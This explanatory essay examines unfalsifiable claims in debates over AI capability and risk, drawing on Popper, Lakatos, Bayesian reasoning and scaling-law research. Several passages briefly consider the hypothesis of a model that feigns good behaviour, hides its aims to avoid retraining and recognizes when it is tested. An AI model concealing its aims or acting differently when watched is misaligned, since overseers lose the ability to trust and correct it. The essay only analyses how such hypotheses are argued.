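# Unfalsifiable escape hatches in arguments about AI capabilities and risk

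## What makes a claim about AI unfalsifiable?

An unfalsifiable claim is one that no possible observation would contradict. The philosopher Karl Popper popularized the idea as a way to distinguish science from pseudoscience, and people who argue about AI now accuse each other of making unfalsifiable claims. Some of their disputes are about capability. Enthusiasts expect AI systems to match or surpass people at most intellectual work, while sceptics doubt that the systems think at all. Other disputes are about risk. Pessimists expect advanced AI to end in disaster on the present course, while optimists expect developers to deal with the dangers as they appear. Some people in every camp rely on escape hatches, which are assumptions or redefinitions that let them hold on to a claim whatever the evidence shows.

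Most of the arguments are about language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data or parameters. Prompting means choosing the text that a user gives the model to work from, and a model may succeed with one prompt and fail with another. A harness is software that developers put around a model to give it tools, memory and repeated attempts. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The catastrophic risk that worries pessimists is that a misaligned system, once more capable than its overseers, would disempower or kill most or all of humanity.

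### Four claims and what would count against them

A typical claim among AI enthusiasts is that larger models will get right whatever today's models get wrong. A mistake by the largest existing model doesn't refute this, because a larger one can always follow. The claim is unfalsifiable unless the person making it names a model size or a date by which the mistakes should be gone.

Sceptics often say that language models only match patterns. Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) introduces a debate on a closely related question, whether chatbots understand or only simulate understanding. The debate was between the linguist Emily Bender, who with her coauthors established the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in one. If a model solves a problem unlike any in its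 training data, someone who makes the pattern-matching claim without elaborating can answer that the pattern was more general than it looked. To make the claim falsifiable, that person would have to name a task that pattern matching cannot do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) summarise its thesis in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*: AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and once they are more powerful than we are, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims only that people are not on course to solve this problem in time "on the first critical try", not that solving it is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the friendliness of present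 chatbots weak evidence against the thesis, because developers trained them to sound friendly. People remaining alive and well long after a superintelligence was built by current methods would plainly refute the thesis, but nobody can observe this without first taking the risk.

Barnett and his coauthors defend the optimists' rival claim that developers make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and patching them. On this view, any new failure is another problem to patch. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds, as a fallback, that if the training recipe that worked on one generation of AI fails on the next, AI systems "might find new ways of aligning a successor". Because the essay sets no limit on what they might find, its optimism can survive the failure of any particular method. Only a failure from which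 nobody recovers would settle the matter beyond dispute, so neither optimism nor pessimism about extinction can be decisively tested before such a failure happens.

### What a claim rules out

Popper's interest in falsifiability began in Vienna in 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that the theory's problem was that it explained cases so easily. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child both act from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think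 of no human behaviour that would contradict the theory. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would look slightly displaced during an eclipse. The theory would have failed if Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no displacement.

Popper concluded that a theory's content lies in what it forbids. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he calls the observations that a theory rules out its potential falsifiers, and he counts a theory as empirical only if it has some. Someone who asserts the theory claims nothing about the observations it permits. For example, suppose someone claims that a language model with more parameters always makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than a smaller one trained on the same data. Any such pair in which the larger model does worse is a potential falsifier. The claim that models will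 keep surprising us has hardly any potential falsifiers.

If a claim predicts a result that we do not observe, the claim is false. This form of argument, called *modus tollens*, is valid. *Confirmation and Refutation of Theories* contrasts it with the invalid argument that a claim is true because we observe the result it predicts. That argument fails because rival claims may predict the same result. A single genuine counter-instance therefore refutes a universal claim that no number of confirming cases could prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* puts this asymmetry at the centre of his thought. In practice, refutation is harder, and Popper himself wanted a reproducible effect before he would call a theory refuted. Every prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, the background assumptions needed to draw it from the claim. This difficulty leads Scientific American's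 *The Idea That a Scientific Theory Can Be ‘Falsified’ Is a Myth* to reject falsification altogether.

Some claims are impossible to refute because of their logical form alone. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2025) points out that no search could refute the claim that an undiscovered chemical element exists between nitrogen and oxygen, because the search would have to cover everywhere and all time. "Some prompt would get the model to do this" has the same form, whereas one successful prompt would refute its denial, "no prompt would". So when two people disagree over whether a model can do a task, only the one who says it cannot risks being refuted, however open-minded or stubborn either may be. Long and skilful searches that find nothing still make the existence claim less believable, even though they cannot refute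 it.

The claim that "scale will fix it" resembles the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is roughly uniform at a large enough scale. When astronomers find irregularities, a defender can always appeal to larger volumes, and can do so forever if space is infinite. Norton grants that this makes the principle unfalsifiable but still regards it as good science. A claim's having this form therefore doesn't by itself make it bad science.

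Karl Popper held that a determined defender can always get round a refutation. He called the ways of doing so "conventionalist stratagems", after a school of philosophers who took the laws of nature to be human conventions that observation could not overturn. He listed four: adding an assumption for the occasion, altering a definition, doubting the experimenter, and doubting the theorist's acumen. People defending claims about AI use all four when they reply that the prompt was poor, that "reasoning" meant something else, that the test was botched, or that the critic has not understood the theory. Any of these replies may be true. Popper proposed accepting a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute, and treating a changed definition as a new theory to be examined afresh. He made an exception for harmless excuses, such as attributing a measurement that nobody can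 repeat to error. He conceded that a theory's logical form does not show whether it is refutable in his sense, so one has to look at what its defenders do.

### Three complaints under one word

People who call a claim unfalsifiable may mean that no possible observation bears on it. Norton's example is a parallel universe that never interacts with ours. An equivalent in AI is the claim that a model lacks real understanding, if "real understanding" means something that would not show in the model's behaviour or in any measurement of the network's workings. Someone who makes this claim cannot consistently cite the model's blunders as support, because no evidence could count for or against it.

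A milder complaint is that no observation available today bears on the claim. Atomism was in this position for most of its history, because its proponents held that atoms were far too small to discern. Norton thinks this weakness was a legitimate concern, but that it would have been "ham-fisted" to class atomism with séance spirits. Claims about what a superintelligence would do with its power are in the same position now. Barnett and his coauthors accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and say that without these the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". That request is reasonable, though a theory that cannot yet meet it may still be true.

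People also call a claim unfalsifiable when it can be tested but its defenders revise it after each failure. Popper put Marxism in this class because its early predictions were testable and turned out false, and its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence. Psychoanalysis, he thought, had never been testable. In AI, an enthusiast might say that the next, larger model will stop inventing references. When that model arrives and still invents them, the enthusiast explains that "larger" meant trained on more data, or that the model after next will stop. Although the original claim was testable and failed, no result can refute the series of replacements.

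Most escape hatches in arguments about AI work by revising a claim to avoid refutation. "It is only pattern matching" becomes testable when the person making the claim names a task that pattern matching cannot do, but becomes untestable again if a model does the task and the person names another. Someone who says "You have not found the right prompt" could limit how many more prompts others must try, but rarely does. Someone who says that a model is only pretending to be safe should expect it to behave worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. If it behaves just as well, they reply that it recognized the test. Someone who says "we will fix problems as they come" could name a problem and a deadline, and then move the deadline.

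It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a theory has been revised or was always vague. Barnett and his coauthors say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models that would be easy to make friendly, and have since insisted that their theory was always compatible with such models. They do not settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted the theory or whether it was always loose enough to fit. Their essay is a reply by the founders of an AI company to its critics, and it quotes no earlier prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares that later failed. To show that a theory was revised, an accuser needs dated statements of both the old version and the new one.

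Being falsifiable does little to support a claim. Norton observes that the flat-earth theory of the nineteenth century had checkable consequences for sailing distances in the far south, but was worthless because the evidence was already against it. He treats unfalsifiability as a symptom, a reason to ask how the claim is connected to evidence and whether anyone has been removing that connection.

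### Defences added and defences built in

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman studied how people cut such connections in practice, in fields from astrology to conspiracy theories. In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) distinguishes two kinds of protection. An immunising strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside a belief system and that makes it more or less invulnerable to evidence or criticism. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief system itself. Nothing in astrology requires horoscopes to be vague, so vagueness is a strategy of astrologers. Freud's doctrine that critics of psychoanalysis are driven by unconscious resistance is a defence mechanism, because it follows from his theory of the mind.

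Blaming the prompt when a model fails a reasoning test is an immunising strategy, because the claim that the model can reason implies nothing about the tester's competence. By contrast, the suspicion that a model is feigning good behaviour does imply that it will behave well under test, since a system with hidden aims would be expected to conceal them if it knew that developers would retrain it for showing them. This defence follows from the hypothesis, but that doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Good behaviour in an ordinary test is about as likely from a safe model as from a skilled pretender, so it is little help in determining which one we have.

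Boudry and Braeckman describe five types of protection, which they do not offer as a complete list:

- With equivocations and moving targets, the holder settles the meaning of a claim after the event, as when a forecaster promises "human-level AI" by a certain year and decides in that year which humans and which tasks were meant.
- Postdiction infers an unseen cause only from its result, much as believers learn that a ritual was faulty from the fact that it did not work; the "right prompt" is often just the name for whichever prompt succeeded.
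- In conspiracy thinking contrary evidence turns into support, so that a model's spotless record shows how well it hides its aims, and the objections of doubters show only who pays them.
- Changing the rules of play disqualifies criticism as such: a sceptic may hold that no test whatever could measure understanding, as some alternative healers hold that every patient is too individual for clinical trials.
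- Invisible escape clauses come to light only after a failure, for instance when a sceptic puts each unexpected success down to some passage in the training data that nobody can inspect.

Boudry admits that the boundary between added and built-in defences is often unclear, because nobody has the authority to decide which claims belong to a theory and which are its defenders' excuses. An excuse can also become part of the theory. "It would have worked with a better harness" may start as an excuse for a language model's failure, but a few years later people may count the harness as part of an AI system. The words "strategy" and "defence" don't imply a plan, since in Boudry's view people can use these moves without deliberating about them.

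### Strong and weak versions of one claim

One form of equivocation is very common in talk about AI. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after the motte-and-bailey castle, in which a dank but nearly impregnable tower on a mound (the motte) protects pleasant, poorly defended land (the bailey). As Shackel explains on the blog Practical Ethics, the bailey represents claims that people want to hold but can defend only lightly, and the motte represents duller claims that they retreat to under pressure. When the critics leave, they return to the bailey. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a blog post that helped popularise the term, uses the example of "reality is socially constructed", which has an uncontroversial reading about how our categories affect what we see.

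Each camp in the AI disputes has its own pair available:

| Camp | Strong version (bailey) | Weak version (motte) |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Scaling alone will produce machines that can do any intellectual work | Larger models have generally done better than smaller ones |
| Sceptics | Language models cannot reason | Developers train language models to predict text |
| Pessimists | Superintelligence built by present methods will kill everyone | Nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe |
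| Optimists | Developers will fix every dangerous flaw in time | Developers have fixed many flaws in past models |

Evidence for the claims in the right-hand column is easy to find, but presenting it as evidence for the stronger claims in the middle column is a fallacy. For example, the fact that developers train a model to predict text does not by itself show which problems the model can solve. Someone who openly gives up the strong version and stops drawing conclusions that depend on it has done nothing wrong and has learned from the criticism.

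Shackel says that the motte and bailey is a doctrine, a body of propositions, and that the fallacies are things people do with it. This distinction matters when different people hold the two parts. A careful researcher may defend only the weak version while a more outspoken ally asserts the strong one, and neither has equivocated. Shackel thinks people who say they accept the whole doctrine are still open to criticism if they advance the strong version while relying on others to defend the weak one. But "enthusiast" and "pessimist" are loose labels, and many of the people they describe never accepted a common doctrine. Before accusing someone of equivocating, a critic should find out which version that person holds and whether their conclusion needs the strong one.

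## When is it reasonable to save a theory with an extra assumption?

Rescuing a claim means keeping it after a prediction fails and blaming an auxiliary assumption instead. People who rely on escape hatches do this constantly. Scientists do it too, and some of their rescues have led to great discoveries. A critic who objected to every rescue would therefore have to object to some of the best science.

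### Why a failed prediction leaves a choice

Suppose someone claims that a language model can plan delivery routes, asks it to plan one, and gets a useless answer. The claim implies that the answer would be good only if the prompt was clear, the list of addresses was correct, and the harness passed the whole list to the model. The useless answer therefore shows that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

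The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that when a prediction in physics fails, at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*). The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs, including logic and mathematics. He held that no single experience obliges us to give up any particular belief, because we can adjust others instead. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem–Quine thesis.

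We can also choose to reject what we call an observation. The philosopher Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines radio astronomers who measure the positions of satellites around a distant star and find that they contradict the best theory of gravitation. The astronomers worked out those positions using a theory about radio signals, so they could reject that theory and keep the theory of gravitation. In AI, a benchmark score similarly depends on assumptions about the answer key, the grading program and whether the model saw the questions in training.

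### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781 and later found that it did not quite follow the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the irregularities. A year later Johann Galle found the planet, Neptune, with a telescope. Mayer (2012) grants that it is a mark of pseudoscience when a research programme does nothing but escape falsification. But Le Verrier and Adams proposed something that others could check, and the check did not depend on whether Newton's laws were true.

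Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury. The planet's orbit itself turns slowly around the sun, but faster than Newton's theory predicted. He attributed the excess to another unknown planet, Vulcan, even closer to the sun. Boone's *The planet Vulcan* dates the first alleged sighting to 1859, and more followed over the next forty years or so. Astronomers described Vulcan's properties in detail. Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed, but there is no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit precisely, without an extra planet.

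Proposing Vulcan was reasonable. The two rescues had the same form, and Le Verrier had better grounds for trying the method the second time because it had already worked once. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy* draws a similar lesson from a paper by Ofer Lahav and Michela Massimi, who point out that it is hard to tell whether a puzzling observation calls for a new object or a new theory. They raise this question about observations of exploding stars in present-day cosmology. The sightings of Vulcan also show that people who expect to find something may report it when it is not there, so a predicted discovery needs to be repeatable before it counts.

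Astronomers did not have to abandon Newton's theory when they gave up on Vulcan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that they knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory, but kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong.

### Rescues that lead to new predictions

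Lakatos proposed judging whether it is reasonable to persist with a theory by looking at a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Supporters of a programme decide not to give up certain central claims, its hard core. When a prediction fails, they instead change the auxiliary assumptions around the core, which form a protective belt. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that the previous one did not, and at least some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. A prediction does not count towards progress if rival theories or common sense already implied it.

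Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its Newtonian orbit. A Newtonian suggests that a small unseen planet is disturbing it, and builds a bigger telescope to look. When nothing turns up, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and sends a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian may question the theory behind its instruments. Each move protects Newton's laws, but also gives astronomers something to look for that they had no earlier reason to expect. Finding the cloud would be a discovery, but if nobody ever finds anything, the research programme eventually degenerates, however inventive the suggestions.

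Some extra assumptions save a theory without adding any new prediction. In the late nineteenth century, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley reported results that contradicted the theory that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz replied that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to produce those results. Gershman quotes Popper's complaint that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". Lakatos made a similar complaint about Marxists, who had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society and explained only afterwards why it happened in Russia.

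By this standard, "the prompt was poor" is a reasonable defense only if someone says what was wrong with the prompt. A defender who says that the model confused two meanings of "stop" in the delivery instructions is predicting that it will plan the route correctly once the wording is changed, and that it will make mistakes on other tasks with the same ambiguity. If both happen, the critic has learned something about the model that the original failure did not show.

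The test's weakness is that it sets no deadline. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. But chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers replied that chemists had not yet purified their samples properly, and they kept saying so for decades while the measurements stayed the same. In 1860 Jean Stas, who had made some of the best measurements, declared the idea unfounded. In the 1880s William Crookes proposed new but mistaken theories of how to separate the supposed mixtures. Then, early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that atoms of different weights can behave identically in every chemical reaction. Chlorine is a mixture of two such kinds of atom, each with a weight close to a whole number. Someone who abandoned Prout's programme in 1860 would have had good reasons,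 but would have missed this discovery.

Lakatos accepted this consequence. He required new predictions to succeed only "intermittently", and said that this left room for dogmatic adherence within the bounds of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that a degenerating programme can always recover. His test therefore helps a researcher decide which rescues deserve work, but it doesn't help bystanders, who are most of the people in disputes about AI, decide how strongly to believe the rescued claim in the meantime.

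### How to divide the blame

Bayesians answer the bystander's question by treating degrees of belief as probabilities and revising them with Bayes' rule, which describes how the probability of a claim changes after an observation. In *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, Strevens (2001) argued that the usual Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem begged the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offered a different one. Gershman used Strevens's formula to explain why people's beliefs survive so much contrary evidence.

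The formula is easiest to follow in an example. Let *h* be the claim that a model can do a certain task, and give it a probability of 0.6. Let *a* be the assumption that the prompt was adequate, with a probability of 0.7. Suppose that the two are independent, and that the model succeeds if both are true and fails otherwise. There are four possibilities:

| Can the model do the task? | Was the prompt adequate? | Probability before the test | Result |
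|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Success |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Failure |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Failure |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Failure |

The model fails. This eliminates the top row and leaves three rows with a total probability of 0.58. The model can do the task in only one of them, which has 0.18 of that total. The new probability of *h* is therefore 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.31. In general:

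P(*h* after failure) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*)) ÷ (1 − P(*h*) × P(*a*))

Now suppose that the observer doubted the prompt and set the probability of *a* at only 0.2. The row in which the model is able but the prompt is poor now has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and failure as a whole has a probability of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Dividing 0.48 by 0.88 gives about 0.55, so *h* has barely fallen from 0.6, because the observer already thought that even an able model would probably fail with this prompt.

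This isn't irrational, but distrusting the prompt protects *h* from a failure only if the observer also gives success a lower probability beforehand. The observer who trusted the prompt gave success a probability of 0.42, while the one who distrusted it could give it only 0.12. Someone who confidently expected the model to succeed cannot claim after the failure that the prompt was probably hopeless all along. The failure does justify some new doubt about the prompt. In the first version of the example, the probability that it was adequate falls from 0.7 to 0.28 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.48. But the calculation that lowered *h* to 0.31 already allows for this doubt, and using it again to raise *h* would count the same failure twice.

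A strong prior belief also protects a claim. An enthusiast who starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.9, with the same trust in the prompt as before, ends at about 0.73. Gershman stresses that this resistance follows from rational inference and need not involve wishful thinking. He also doesn't treat ad hoc assumptions as a special category. He takes "ad hoc" to describe an assumption that was improbable beforehand but would make the awkward result likely if true.

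The figures also depend on how well the excuse explains the failure. In the example, an inadequate prompt guarantees failure. If a capable model would succeed half the time with an inadequate prompt, blaming the prompt is less convincing, and *h* falls from 0.6 to about 0.18 instead of 0.31.

People seem to adjust for distrust. Gershman describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for gold in two mines. In one condition they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and in another that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold, but they never knew when. They learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, as they should have, since the tycoon never planted rocks. They also leaned towards good news overall. Their suspicions were reasonable because the experimenters had told them about the bandit and the tycoon. But unfounded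 distrust also shields beliefs from evidence, and the tobacco industry exploited this by undermining faith in research on smoking.

For this reason, some philosophers doubt that the calculation settles what to blame. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the Bayesian approach does not solve Duhem's problem, but that scientists often do, by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) makes a related argument on Popper's behalf, that auxiliary assumptions can themselves be tested and scientists can use the results when they decide what to blame.

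A dispute from the 1920s shows how such a test works. Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which they took as evidence that atoms under radioactive bombardment were emitting charged particles. Rutherford's assistants saw none in similar experiments. According to Gershman, James Chadwick then showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have been emitted. His test of the observers did not assume either side was right about the atoms.

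A separate test of this kind can provide the numbers for the Bayesian calculation. Suppose several skilled people follow the same prompt without difficulty, and this raises the probability that the prompt was adequate to 0.95. The model's failure would then lower *h* from 0.6 to about 0.07. Checking the prompt makes the failure far more informative, so an enthusiast who blames the prompt but opposes checking it is protecting the claim from evidence.

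### The price of flexibility

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one claim divided by its probability under a rival. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.9 under one claim and 0.5 under a rival. If the result occurs, the odds shift toward the claim by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. If it does not occur, the relevant probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, so the odds shift toward the rival by a factor of 5. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should give the claim a probability of about 64% in the first case and 17% in the second.

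A failure would have cut support for the claim much more than a success would have raised it, because the claim made the bolder prediction. Its defender could avoid this risk by loosening the claim until it also gave the result a probability of 0.5, but then neither outcome would be evidence for or against it. The defender cannot say after a success that the claim had made success 90% likely, and after a failure that it had made failure 90% likely, because the probabilities of a result and of its absence must add up to 1.

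If an observation would support a claim, its absence must therefore count against the claim. The probabilities of an observation and its absence add up to 1, so if the observation is more probable under the claim than under the rival, its absence must be less probable under the claim than under the rival. Your current confidence must also equal the average of what your confidence would be after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is. So if one outcome would raise your confidence, the other must lower it. In the example, the result has a 70% chance of occurring, and 70% of 64% plus 30% of 17% is about 50%, the observer's starting confidence.

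The two effects need not be equal in size. Suppose a test has leaked into a model's training data, so that a model with the relevant skill would pass with probability 0.95 and one without it with probability 0.9. A pass then favours the skill by less than 1.06 to 1, whereas a failure counts against it by 2 to 1. A sceptic can reasonably give the pass little weight and take the failure seriously. If the test is difficult and the prompt clumsy, an enthusiast can reasonably treat a pass as strong evidence and a failure as weak evidence. But neither can reasonably treat one outcome as evidence and the other as no evidence.

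### Theories that predict missing evidence

Critics often call conspiracy theories self-sealing, because believers can attribute missing or contrary evidence to a cover-up. Some philosophers defend the theories by pointing out that real conspirators do hide what they have done, so a true theory about them predicts that evidence will be missing or misleading. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, mention the Watergate scandal, when people were right to distrust the Nixon administration's initial defence. Anyone who had dropped their suspicions because official denials could not refute them would have dropped a true theory. Defenders add that Duhem's point applies to every theory, so being easy to rescue is not a special fault of conspiracy theories, and we should judge each one on its own evidence.

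Poth and Dolega support part of this defence with Strevens's formula. If someone firmly believes that a government is deceptive, but only weakly believes that one of its reports is honest, then finding that the report contradicts the firm belief should mostly lower their trust in the report. Resisting counterevidence is therefore not irrational in itself.

If a plot would probably be well hidden, the absence of evidence may count for little against a conspiracy theory, but it cannot support the theory. Suppose a plot would have a 90% chance of leaving no trace. If there were no plot, there would almost certainly be no trace either. Finding no trace therefore counts slightly against the plot, by about 1.1 to 1. A similar problem arises when an AI system suspected of hiding its aims behaves well.

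Signs of concealment can be evidence of a plot. If plotters would destroy a set of files with probability 0.6, and an innocent office would lose them with probability 0.2, then finding the files gone favours the plot by 3 to 1. But a believer who accepts this must also accept that finding them intact would count against the plot by 2 to 1.

The believer might then say that the plotters forged the intact files. That is possible, but it requires a bigger or more skilful plot, and each enlargement makes the theory less probable. Suppose an innocent explanation predicted three pieces of evidence, and the conspiracy theory can accommodate each only with an enlargement that had an even chance of being true. Together, the three pieces favour the innocent explanation by 8 to 1, even though the conspiracy theory's defender has answered every objection. Boudry sets the limit at theories that only preternaturally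 intelligent and powerful conspirators could save.

Very few theories could withstand every possible observation. According to Poth and Dolega, the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano thinks a conspiracy theory could do so only if it were too general to make specific predictions. People usually believe something more specific, such as who carried out the plot and how, and evidence can count against that. Poth and Dolega suggest that if belief in conspiracy theories is irrational, the fault lies in how the beliefs develop over a long period. A sensible person's beliefs should eventually settle into a stable set that evidence supports well. A believer who has to keep replacing one excuse with another never reaches that point, even if each replacement seemed reasonable at the time.

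### Three questions to ask about a rescue

An extra assumption is more reasonable if it was likely before the prediction failed. In 1845 astronomers had good reason to think that undiscovered planets might exist, since Uranus had been discovered only in 1781. Someone who blames a harness for cutting off a model's input has a good case if users had already reported that fault. The case is weaker if the same person had inspected the harness before the test and said it worked.

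Saving a theory with an extra assumption is more reasonable if the assumption predicts something new. Le Verrier and Adams predicted where astronomers would find Neptune. If the harness did cut off the input, the model should succeed with a shorter list of addresses and fail on other tasks with long inputs. It also matters whether anyone has checked the predictions. The Vulcan hypothesis led to new predictions too, but keeping it became less reasonable as careful searches failed to confirm the sightings.

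One test of an extra assumption is whether its defender would have made it whatever the result. A hidden planet could explain only certain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the details of those irregularities determined where it had to be. By contrast, an enthusiast may blame the prompt for every failure without reading it, and a sceptic may attribute every success to memorised answers without checking whether the problems were new. Like the flashes that Pettersson's assistants reported, these excuses appear under all conditions, so they are no evidence about the case in hand. The prompt may still have been bad, or the answers memorised, but someone has to examine that prompt or those problems to find out.

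## Does "scale will fix it" rule anything out?

People often say "scale will fix it" when someone shows them a language model making a foolish mistake. They may mean that a model's errors in predicting text shrink along a known curve as developers use more computation, or that useful abilities improve as those errors shrink. The boldest version is that a particular defect, such as inventing references, will be gone by a stated scale. Researchers have thoroughly tested the claim about prediction errors, and enthusiasts often cite those tests to support the slogan. But a model can become better at predicting text and still invent references.

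### What the scaling curve forbids

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure how well a model predicts, developers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some developers report perplexity, which is the same measurement on a different scale. Developers usually take this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model only learns to predict text.

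In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss fell smoothly as they used more computation. Researchers often write the curve like this:

loss = floor + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the amount of computation, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest is the reducible loss. Kaplan's team found that *b* was about 0.05. Using ten times the computation then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

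This claim is highly falsifiable because it gives a number in advance. Suppose the floor is 1 and a model has a loss of 2. With ten times the computation, the loss should be 1.89. If researchers can measure loss to within 0.01, a result of 1.95 or 1.80 would contradict the prediction. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used up to ten thousand times less computation.

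Even this claim has escape hatches. The curve has three adjustable numbers, and someone who re-estimates them after every new model can make the curve fit almost any results. The numbers also hold only for a particular network design, training method and set of data, so a forecaster whose prediction fails can blame a change in one of these. But developers keep records of such changes, so others inside the company can check that excuse.

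### Why the slogan survives every failure

"Scale will fix it" includes no number or deadline against which it could be tested. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) named the broader idea behind the slogan, that increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge as developers train larger networks on more data. This hypothesis has no deadline either.

Emergence makes it harder to challenge a claim that scale will fix a problem when the claim sets no deadline. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If abilities do appear this way, today's models can fail completely and the next size up, or the one after that, can still succeed. An enthusiast can then say that a complete lack of progress is no evidence against the claim.

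Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and counts it as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right 0.5^5 of the time, or 3%. At 80% per digit the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump on the all-or-nothing score. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Schaeffer's team examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

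A user who needs the correct sum may still care only about the all-or-nothing score, but the digit-by-digit score is far more useful for predicting how the next model will do. If the digit-by-digit score has been rising with model size, that is a reason to expect success at a larger size, whereas the enthusiast has little evidence that the ability is about to emerge if the score has stayed flat through several increases in size.

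The word "scale" has also changed meaning. In 2020 people mostly used it for the number of parameters. In 2022 DeepMind showed that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion that used the same amount of training computation, because Chinchilla learned from more data. "Scale" then came to include data. From 2024 many people extended it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, and to the computation a model uses while working out an answer, as when reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

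These extensions make it hard to say what caused an improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability. Three of them sped up, and reasoning models improved roughly two to three times faster than other models. But developers had started using more reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time and written reasoning in the same few months, so the trends cannot separate their effects. An enthusiast who said in 2021 that more parameters would fix reasoning cannot count the result as a success merely because people now call all of these "scale". By Popper's rule for changed definitions, the broader claim is a new theory and needs its own tests.

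### Do abilities follow the loss?

In 2022 and 2023, researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse. They gave awards to eleven tasks. In one, models had to judge whether someone had been right to take a bet with known odds, and larger models increasingly judged the bet by how it turned out. The results are good evidence against the claim that every ability improves with size, at least over the range of models tested.

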